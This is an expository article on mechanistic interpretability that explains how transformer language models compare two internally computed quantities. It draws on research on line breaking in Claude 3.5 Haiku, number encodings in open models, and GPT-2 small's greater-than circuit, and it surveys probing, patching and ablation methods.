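# How transformers compare two internally computed quantities to make decisions

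## What counts as a comparison inside a transformer

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Some of these predictions depend on which of two quantities is larger. Often neither quantity appears in the text, so the network has to compute both before comparing them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have traced a few such comparisons in detail.

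Line breaking is one example, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). One prompt is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters, whose unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line is 42 characters long, leaving room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten, including the space and the period, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it. The model receives none of these lengths as input. It receives tokens as integers that don't show their width, and the only evidence of the 50-character limit is where the earlier lines ended.

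### The parts that do the work

For every token a transformer keeps a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by addition. If we leave out a normalization step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it, the residual stream after layer $L$ is

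$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token starts with. A quantity can lie along one direction in this space, meaning a line along which one can read its value or change it. A second quantity can lie along another direction of the same vector without overwriting the first.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at that token and every earlier one. The attention score for a pair of tokens is

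$$s = \frac{x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

with $x_q$ and $x_k$ the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the head's learned matrices, and $d$ the size of its query and key vectors. The score is bilinear: hold either residual-stream vector fixed and it becomes a linear function of the other. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head copies information from the other tokens in proportion to those weights.

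The feed-forward part of a layer, or MLP, processes each token separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. In the original transformer, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many newer models use gated variants, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. In these variants, one weighted sum controls how much of another gets through.

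After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream at the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### From two quantities to an answer

Deciding whether 7 is greater than 9 is a smaller problem than line breaking. A network that does this by comparing the numbers must go through roughly these steps.

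1. It encodes both numbers in the residual stream, for example as 7 units along one direction and 9 units along another.
2. It brings them together. The numbers usually sit at different tokens, so an attention head copies one to the other's token, or the attention score itself combines them.
3. It forms the margin, the signed difference between the two: 7 − 9 = −2.
4. It applies a nonlinear function that turns the margin into something close to yes or no.
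5. It acts on the result by raising some logits and lowering others.

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a sequence much like this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, when it names the larger of two numbers.

A linear map is enough for the third step, since weights of 1 and −1 give the difference. It is not enough for the fourth. Suppose a linear map, with any constant added, gave 1 for 8 against 7 and also 1 for 9 against 7. Raising the first number would then have no effect on the output, so the map would give 1 for 6 against 7 as well, which is wrong. Two ReLU neurons solve the problem for whole numbers. With margin $m$, the expression

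$$\text{ReLU}(m) - \text{ReLU}(m-1)$$

equals 0 whenever $m \le 0$ and 1 whenever $m \ge 1$. For 7 against 9 it gives 0 − 0 = 0, for 9 against 7 it gives 2 − 1 = 1, and for 99 against 7 it gives 92 − 91 = 1. The margin in this construction exists only as the input to two neurons. Someone who searched the residual stream for a value of −2 might find nothing, even though the network compares correctly.

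Attention can also compare two numbers, because its score depends on two tokens at once and the softmax is nonlinear, but the numbers have to be encoded suitably. If each number lies on a single direction and nothing else enters the score, the head can only multiply them, which doesn't show which is larger, since 7 × 9 and 9 × 7 are both 63. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about line breaking, where the product of line length and line width keeps growing with no natural threshold. An extra coordinate lets the head subtract instead. If the query has the entries (7, 1) and the key has the entries (1, −9), their dot product is 7 − 9 = −2. If the only other token has a score of zero, the softmax turns a score of −2 into a weight of 0.12 and a score of +2 into 0.88. This is the smallest arrangement that works, and Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses curved encodings with several dimensions.

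Real tasks may also chain comparisons. For the aluminum prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku first compares the current line length with the line width to estimate the space left, then compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

### Thresholds, matches and competing logits

Some apparent comparisons test only one varying quantity against a fixed threshold, which is stored in the weights and stays the same for every input. A model that broke every line after 45 characters would be doing this. In a sense every ReLU neuron does it, since each one switches on when its weighted sum passes a constant. A neuron is a comparator when that sum contains two varying quantities with opposite signs, so that it tests the margin between them against the constant.

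Adding the same amount $c$ to both quantities distinguishes a true comparison from a test of one quantity against a fixed threshold. The comparison does not change, because $(a + c) - (b + c) = a - b$, whereas a single quantity can cross the threshold. In the aluminum example, adding 20 to both the line length and the line width gives 62 characters on a 70-character line, which still leaves eight, so the word still does not fit. The 45-character rule would keep the word on the line at 42 characters but break the line at 62. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to all of them, predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. A single cutoff on line length could not give the right breaks at all of these widths.

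An output that never changes passes the criterion trivially, so raising one quantity alone must also be able to flip the answer. A neuron that computes $a - 0.8b$ changes by $0.2c$ when both quantities rise by $c$, which puts it somewhere between a comparator and a threshold. The shift must also be equal in the network's own units. If the encoding were logarithmic, 7 and 9 would be 0.25 apart but 107 and 109 only 0.02 apart. Adding 100 to both would preserve the sign of the margin, but a little noise could then reverse the answer. Testing the criterion on activations (the vectors and neuron outputs a network produces on a given input) therefore requires locating both quantities first.

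A match test checks whether two things agree, not which is larger. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found some heads that attend from the color to the fruit when the two fit, and others that do so when they clash. Swapping the two quantities reverses the result of a comparison but not of a match, so it distinguishes them better than adding the same amount to both numbers, which changes neither result. The distinction is not sharp, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line with heads that respond when the line length is a set distance below the line width, which is a match at an offset used as a comparison.

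Every prediction also ends with a competition between logits. If the line break had a logit of 12 and "aluminum" a logit of 10, the softmax would make the break $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so this competition also meets the equal-shift criterion. But it isn't evidence of a comparison in earlier layers, because a model that had memorized the right continuation could produce the same two logits without counting characters. Establishing that a network compared length with width requires looking at those earlier layers, and the methods for doing so differ considerably in what they can show.

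### What each research method can show

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a quantity from activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of several smaller language models to pick the larger of two numbers in different notations. The classifier could do this even when the numbers were close, yet the models answered only 50–70% of such questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Researchers can also find only the quantities they think to probe for. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking using probing and patching with no other guide, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of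 token position and line width.

Activation patching tests use more directly. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves. The measure is often a logit difference (LD), the logit of the correct answer minus that of a competitor. One can express the result as the fraction of the original behavior that the patch restores:

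$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here "clean" is the run that supplies the activation and "corrupt" is the run that receives it. A value near 1 shows that the activation can drive the output, but not that the network normally works this way. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that causal claims from patching depend on the usually unstated assumption that the patch does not activate an otherwise dormant parallel pathway.

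Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on two quantities jointly, as comparisons do. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work through an idealized case with two components whose outputs are $a$ and $b$, where $b$ normally follows $a$ as $b = ma + c$. Patching the first component moves the pair along that line. Patching the second changes $b$ and leaves $a$ at its original value $a_0$. The term $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ is zero in both experiments, so adding any multiple of it to an explanation doesn't change the predicted results. Patching both components together can reveal whether the term is present.

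Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches never missed the interaction completely, but in 171 runs joint patching made it more than ten times as visible (in mean square). But for a well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Single patches can therefore be quite reliable, but researchers need to check whether they are.

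Interchange intervention accuracy uses patching to score a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements. The researcher specifies an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the value of the first number", and picks the part of the network that is thought to hold it. Replacing that part's activations on one input with its activations on another should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts, and the score is the share of cases in which it does. If the variable's location is unknown, distributed alignment search trains a rotation of activation space to find directions that score well.

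That search can produce false positives. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rotation with a flexible nonlinear map and reached 100% on a task of working out which of two people receives something, even though the language models had random, untrained weights. A high score therefore means little unless the map is simple. Hindupur and colleagues restrict themselves to single directions and small subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They mostly claim only sufficiency, meaning that patching these directions and subspaces changes the answer, but the model may also have other ways to compute it.

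Ablation tests whether a component or subspace is necessary by removing it and measuring what the model loses. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that carries the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break, which is good evidence that the subspace serves predicting line breaks in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results can depend on whether the missing part is replaced with zeros, an average or values from another input. A null result is also weak evidence, because redundant pathways may preserve the behavior. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks for several kinds of evidence together, including patches that restore the behavior, ablations that destroy it, and effects that carry over to held-out examples.

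Sparse dictionary methods rely less than these methods on a guess about where to look or what to look for. They learn a large set of units, called features, and rewrite each activation as a sum of the few that are active on that input. People then label the features by looking at what activates them, so they can find a quantity nobody had thought to probe for. However, the set of features is not unique. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were absent from a smaller one for the same model. A dictionary can also split one smoothly varying quantity across several features with overlapping ranges, which makes it harder to recognize that they represent a single quantity.

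An attribution graph connects the features that are active on a single prompt, with edges for how strongly each pushes the others up or down. The graph for the aluminum prompt gave Gurnee and colleagues their first outline of the line-breaking computation. The standard version of such a graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the original's MLPs, and it holds the attention weights fixed. It can show that information passed from one token to another, but not why the head attended there, which is the step that matters when the comparison happens inside an attention score. Kamath and colleagues recover this step by using the bilinearity of the score. They write both residual-stream vectors as sums of features, and the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of query-side and key-side features. It is still hard to determine why the head did not attend to the other tokens,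 since the softmax sets every score against all the rest.

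## How models encode the quantities they compare

How a network can compare two quantities depends on how it encodes them, and researchers have found two main kinds of code. In the simpler one, a quantity lies along a direction. If $b$ stands for everything else in the residual stream and $u$ is the direction, the vector for a quantity $q$ is

$$h = b + q\,u$$

Going from 41 to 42 then changes the vector in exactly the same way as going from 141 to 142. In the other kind of code, the quantity lies on a manifold, a curve $\gamma$ that bends through several dimensions:

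$$h = b + \gamma(q)$$

Here the step from 41 to 42 can point a different way from the step from 141 to 142.

Encoding a quantity along a single direction makes the margin between two values easy to compute, while encoding it along a curve leaves more room to keep neighboring values apart. The same curve may serve both purposes. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) proposes that projecting a curve onto a line supports operations that depend on order, while the remaining dimensions help distinguish individual values.

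### Birth years along a direction

Much of the evidence for directions comes from facts about people and places. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked four open models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" The questions covered six properties, including birth year, population and latitude, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and looked for directions that predicted the model's answer.

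They used partial least squares, which finds directions along which activations vary together with a chosen quantity. It needs fewer directions than the more familiar principal component analysis, which finds those along which activations vary most, whatever the reason. In Llama 2 13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, seven partial least squares components predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91, meaning they accounted for 91% of its variation. Elevation was the exception among the six properties, with an R² of 0.43. Across the models, two to six dimensions were generally enough to capture 95% of what the method could recover, so this "direction" is usually a small subspace.

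To test whether the model uses these components, Heinzerling and Inui added different amounts of a single component to the activations. The fifth of the top six components was the most reliable, even though the first covaries most with birth year. Llama 2 13B normally gives Popper's birth year as 1902. The largest positive edit along the fifth component changed the answer to 2012, and the largest negative edit changed it to 1880. Across 100 people not used in the fitting, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated year averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that the answer always rises with the edit.

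The answers moved in jumps, with plateaus between them. Edits to the encoded population of Zittau, a German town, moved the answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, roughly China's population, and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the world's. The direction therefore preserves the order of quantities better than the distances between them. A comparison can still come out right, because the difference between the two quantities keeps its sign.

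The edits also had side effects. Changing a person's birth year shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, because people born later tend to die later. But side effects were common across properties. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.58 for side effects and 0.85 for intended effects. In Llama 2 7B, the two were closer, at 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent many properties in a general small-to-large subspace and convert it into years or populations depending on context.

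### Changing who was born first

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether the directions models use to state a birth year are also the ones they use to decide who was born earlier. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) with yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used instruction-tuned models, studying birth year, death year and latitude in Llama 3 8B, and only birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

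The researchers first discarded people and places whose dates or latitudes the model did not know. With the best of ten phrasings, Llama 3 8B then answered about 75% of the birth and death questions correctly, but only 56% of the latitude questions, which is close to chance. They then fitted partial least squares to the activations at the last token of each name in the comparison question. Five components predicted each of the three attributes with an R² above 0.8.

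For the intervention, they left the first name alone and changed the activation $h$ at the last token of the second name, one layer at a time:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the first component and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. They counted how often the answer flipped, and compared this with pushes in a random direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues plot the share of flipped answers layer by layer and give no overall percentage. In Llama 3 8B the birth-year and death-year components clearly flipped more answers than random directions did. For latitude the advantage was small, as one might expect when the model is barely answering the question.

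The effect appeared only in the earlier layers. It disappeared about halfway through Llama 3 8B. In Mistral 7B it peaked around layer 11 of 32 and was gone by layer 16. In Qwen2.5-7B it peaked near layers 3 and 12 of 28 and was gone by about layer 16. Attention has probably copied the year to later tokens by then, so editing it at the name no longer has an effect.

These results are good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model uses it to compare the two years. The measure counts any flip in the answer, including one opposite to what the edit should cause. The edits also changed only the second person's year, so a model that tested that year against a fixed threshold could produce the same flips. Shifting both years by the same amount and finding the answer unchanged would help rule this out. The Qwen2.5-7B result also calls for caution, because the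 model got at most 58% of the birth comparisons right with any phrasing, and under 10% with four of the phrasings.

### Numbers stored digit by digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) argue that models store each digit of a number in the text separately, based partly on the mistakes of Llama 3 8B. They asked it for the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. If the model stored each number as a single noisy value, it should rarely confuse 121 with 921 and struggle mostly with pairs like 121 and 122. But its accuracy was 94% when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had gotten a single digit wrong.

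Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit as a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

These probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. The same method did much worse in other bases, with 67% and 72% in base 5 and at most 16% in the rest. A probe for the whole value on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama 3 8B, because its tokenizer gives each number from 0 to 999 a single token, so the model never receives the digits separately.

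To test whether these circles affect the model's output, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's position to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit this way should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a linear direction gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have some causal role, but Levy and Geva allow that the model may also encode the same number in other ways.

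*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) presents evidence that models encode a number's value along a direction in activation space. Levy and Geva object that linear probes track this value closely but seldom recover it exactly. Addition needs exact values, but comparing 200 with 700 needs only rough magnitudes. Encoding each digit as a point on a circle is awkward for comparison, because 9 sits next to 0 and no projection onto a line puts all ten digits in order. Digit circles may be more resistant to noise, since a 1% error can turn 120 into 121 on a number line but is too small to turn one digit into another on a circle.

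### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case of a long curved code is Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters since the last line break, which it uses in line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues first tested a linear probe, which read this count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. The code is curved even though such a high R² looks like strong evidence for a single direction.

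They then averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 mean vectors formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three principal components. It took the top six components to capture 95% of the vectors' variance, whereas one component would be enough if the count lay along a straight line.

A sparse dictionary had already picked out pieces of this curve, as ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, two features are active at most counts, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues closely reconstructed the curve from these ten features alone, with slight kinks near each feature. The ranges widen as the count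 grows, so the encoding is coarser for long lines. Dictionaries of three different sizes produced very similar ranges, which suggests that the division is not an accident of one dictionary.

### Resolution, dimensions and ringing

The model represents the character count along a curve in six dimensions partly because it has to distinguish neighboring counts, such as 41 and 42 or 149 and 150. If it used a single straight direction, equal steps large enough to survive noise would make the vector for 150 very long. The normalization before each layer would also make high counts harder to tell apart, because it preserves mainly the vector's angle. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10 and each character adds 1 at right angles to it. Counts of 1 and 2 are then 5.6 degrees apart, but counts of 149 and 150 are less than 0.03 degrees apart.

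At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own dimension, at right angles to all the others. This would take 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also handle errors badly, because the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the one for 140, so a slight miscount would produce an unrelated vector. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. It keeps all the vectors at a similar length, with nearby counts similar and distant ones separate.

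The compromise leaves a trace that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. One would expect the similarity between two counts to fall steadily as they move apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it falls below zero, then rises above zero again at larger distances. A small example shows why. Place the counts around a circle, so that each has an angle $t$, and encode them in five dimensions:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos t,\ \sqrt2\sin t,\ \sqrt2\cos 2t,\ \sqrt2\sin 2t\right)$$

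The similarity of two codes then depends only on the angle $\Delta$ between them:

$$v_s \cdot v_t = \frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical counts and 0 for counts 72 degrees apart. It drops to −0.25 near 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. A single sharp peak would need many more cosine waves, and each wave requires two dimensions. Adding dimensions narrows the peak, which improves resolution, but also adds ripples.

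Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelled the rest. The rippled codes they call optimal are optimal for these simplified problems, which treat the counts as a closed circle. The real count starts at 1 and loses precision as it grows. Even so, cosine waves explain at most 10% less of the real curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

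### Building the count from token lengths

The model must construct this curve from the lengths of individual tokens, which its token embeddings (the vectors tokens start with) already encode. A single attention head could do a simple version of the job. Let the head give each token since the last line break an attention weight $\alpha$, and give the rest of its attention to the line break, which contributes nothing. If a token of length $\ell_i$ contributes $\ell_i u$, the output after $j$ tokens is

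$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\,\ell_i\,u = \alpha\,c\,u$$

where $c$ is the character count. This gives a direction, and it stops working after $1/\alpha$ tokens, when the attention runs out.

Claude 3.5 Haiku divides the work of counting the characters in a line among several heads. Each head attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads make this switch at different points. One layer-0 head attends to the line break for about four tokens, and during that time its output favors counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the line break entirely, its output defaults to about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. The head adjusts this estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

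Each layer-0 head's output lies almost along a single line, but the lines point in different directions and the heads respond over different ranges, so the sum of their outputs traces a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Layer-1 heads refine this estimate using token lengths, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this account because they found that attention outputs affect the count representation four times as much as MLP outputs do.

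Some counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. As the account predicted, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. The few with larger effects were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

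### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Two more direct tests targeted the six-dimensional subspace. Removing any part of the residual stream could do some harm, so Gurnee and colleagues also deleted random subspaces of the same size as a control for the ablation that damaged line-break predictions.

The second test changed the count instead of deleting it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count, 42, and added the mean vector for another count $c$:

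$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

The intervention changed the character count at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, keeping the count at "also" six characters lower than the count at "called". Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

Both tests show that the subspace matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the curve's curvature, because replacing one mean vector with another also moves the activation along any straight direction that tracks the count. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curvature is that the attention heads that read this representation rotate the curve for the character count to line it up with the curve for the line width.

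### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe succeeds whenever a curve rises steadily along some direction, regardless of its shape in other directions. For example, on a helix with coordinates $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, a probe that reads the third coordinate recovers $t$ with an R² of 1, yet an attention head could take its input entirely from the first two.

The probe's accuracy doesn't help to choose between the two descriptions either. For counts spaced evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 means a typical error of about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained classifiers to pick the exact count out of 150. These classifiers don't assume a straight line, and they were off by about five characters too. Both errors are larger than the two characters by which "aluminum." overruns its line.

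*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) offers a similar explanation for conflicting findings about how models represent written numbers. Some researchers found that models place numbers on a logarithmically compressed manifold, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes worked best. These findings can both be right if the representation is compressed overall but locally close enough to linear for a linear probe to work.

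A model can represent numbers on a curve without using the curve to compare them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also represents numbers on a curved manifold, but Hindupur and colleagues found that it compares them along a single direction. A linear probe could score well on both models, even though one uses the curve to compare numbers and the other uses a line through it.

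## Greater-than in GPT-2: raising every later year

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) gave the first detailed account of how a pretrained language model makes a comparison. It studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32.

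Only one of the two numbers being compared, 32, appears in the prompt. The other is the ending, which the model has yet to choose from up to a hundred candidates. GPT-2 small computes the logits of all possible next tokens together, so it can compare 32 with every candidate at once by raising the logits of later years relative to earlier ones. It doesn't have to bring together two numbers from different parts of the prompt, as a model must when asked which of two numbers is larger.

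### Measuring the behavior

Hanna and colleagues filled the template with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 small's tokenizer splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32". The researchers left out years that it keeps as one token, such as 1700, because the model would never see "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text. They also dropped the first and last remaining year of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending. This left 768 start years between 1000 and 1899, from which they generated 10,000 examples.

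Their main measure is the probability difference. If $Y$ stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_c$ for the probability of the ending $c$, it is

$$\sum_{c>Y} p_c - \sum_{c\le Y} p_c$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. If all of its probability went to two-digit endings, this would mean about 91% on valid endings and 9% on invalid ones. Its most likely ending was valid every time.

A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on this measure without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured the sharpness of the cutoff, $p_{Y+1} - p_{Y-1}$, which would be about zero for such a model. It averaged only 6.0% in GPT-2 small, partly because the model spreads its probability over many valid years, typically the first 15 to 20 after the start. The cutoff also generally moved with the start year, as one would expect of a true comparison.

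### Tracing the circuit

To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. Changing a component's output normally affects everything downstream, but path patching changes only what the component sends along a chosen route. For example, it can change what MLP 10 sends directly to the logits without changing the input to MLP 11. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. A component that normally favors years above 32 will then favor years above 01, including many wrong answers.

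Hanna and colleagues worked backward from the logits and found that MLPs 8 to 11 contributed most (the numbering starts at 0, so these are the last four). Because "32" comes several tokens before the end, attention heads have to carry the start year forward to these MLPs. The seven heads that do this are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, where 9.1 means head 1 in layer 9.

1. At the token "32", MLPs 0 to 3 and a few heads in layer 0 prepare the information that later heads will copy.
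2. At the final token, the seven heads attend to "32" and copy it. If one converts their outputs directly into logits, they favor the token "32" over every other token in the vocabulary.
3. MLP 8 takes in this information and mostly passes its results to the later MLPs.
4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of endings above 32.
5. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start, which puts a limit on how long the event lasts.

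The heads alone would push the model toward 32, a wrong answer, so the MLPs must turn a copy of the start year into a preference for later years. Path patching shows that MLP 10 affects the logits mostly directly, while MLP 8 affects them mostly indirectly. Cutting MLP 10's direct effect lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its effect through MLP 11. Cutting MLP 8's direct effect lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its indirect effect.

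To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues gave its connections the normal prompt and the rest of the model the 01 version. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, because the circuit now favored years soon after 01, most of which were too early. This is strong evidence that the circuit carries the start year's influence on the answer. It tells us less about how GPT-2 small recognizes that a later year should come next, because that is true of both versions of the prompt.

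### How neurons add up to a step

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them individually made almost no difference. Even the important ones can't compute greater-than alone. Together, the neurons change the logit of an ending $c$ by

$$\sum_j a_j(Y)\,w_{j,c}$$

where $a_j(Y)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ for start year $Y$, and $w_{j,c}$ is a fixed weight from that neuron to the ending. The start year can make a neuron's effect stronger or weaker, but it can't move the point where that effect changes from lowering endings to raising them.

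Several neurons with different cutoffs can produce a step that moves. Suppose four neurons have cutoffs at 22, 32, 42 and 52. Each raises every ending above its cutoff by its activation and lowers every other ending by the same amount. The neuron with cutoff $t$ responds most strongly to start years near $t$:

$$a_t(Y) = \max\left(0,\ 2 - \frac{|Y-t|}{10}\right)$$

For a start year of 32, the activations are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The ending 33 lies above the first two cutoffs, so its logit changes by 1 + 2 − 1 = +2. The ending 32 lies above only the first, so its logit changes by 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The totals for three start years are:

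| Ending | Start year 32 | Start year 37 | Start year 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00–22 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 23–32 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 33–42 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 43–52 | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| 53–99 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

With a start year of 32, the four-point gap makes 33 about 55 times as likely as 32, if the two are otherwise equally likely. With a start year of 42, the same gap appears between 42 and 43. A start year of 37 falls between two cutoffs, so these four neurons affect the end years 37 and 38 equally. More neurons with cutoffs in between would sharpen the step.

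The real neurons are less regular. One of the ten most important in MLP 10 favors late endings whatever the start year. Another lowers all endings when the start year is in about the last decade of the century, where few valid endings remain. Together, the ten roughly compute greater-than. The top 100 or 200 do so much more sharply, with logits consistently rising from the start year to the next.

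GPT-2 small could carry out this scheme without subtracting one year from another. Its weights could link each start year to the endings that follow it, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit may work internally as a lookup table. The result would still depend on which number is larger, even if the model never represented the difference between them.

### The order of the years

The representations that feed the MLPs arrange the years in order. Hanna and colleagues took one example for each of 97 start years and plotted the activations at the final token along their first two principal components. In the input to MLP 8, the years ran clockwise in order. They were also in order in the output of head 7.10, which is part of the circuit, but not in the output of head 7.8, which is outside it. The token embeddings already have much of this structure, although 02 to 09 sit apart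 from the other years.

The researchers could not show causally that this geometry mattered. Deleting the dimensions found by principal component analysis barely changed the model's performance. They also erased the start year from the attention heads' outputs with LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could recover about it, but the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. LEACE could leave a nonlinear code for the year intact, so the result doesn't show that geometry is irrelevant.

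The worked example gives one reason to think that GPT-2 represents the start year with more than a single straight direction. The neurons in the example respond most to start years in the middle of a range. With a single straight direction, the weighted sum feeding each neuron could only rise or only fall as the year increased. Either a curved code or a separate direction for each year would allow a peak in the middle. The heads' strong preference for the exact token "32" is compatible with separate directions.

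### Where else the circuit works, and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts in which a larger number should follow. For "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the original circuit alone recovered 98.8% of GPT-2 small's performance. For a price range such as "$1732 to $17", it recovered 88.9%. For a rising list of years, it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and attention heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised this to 90.3%.

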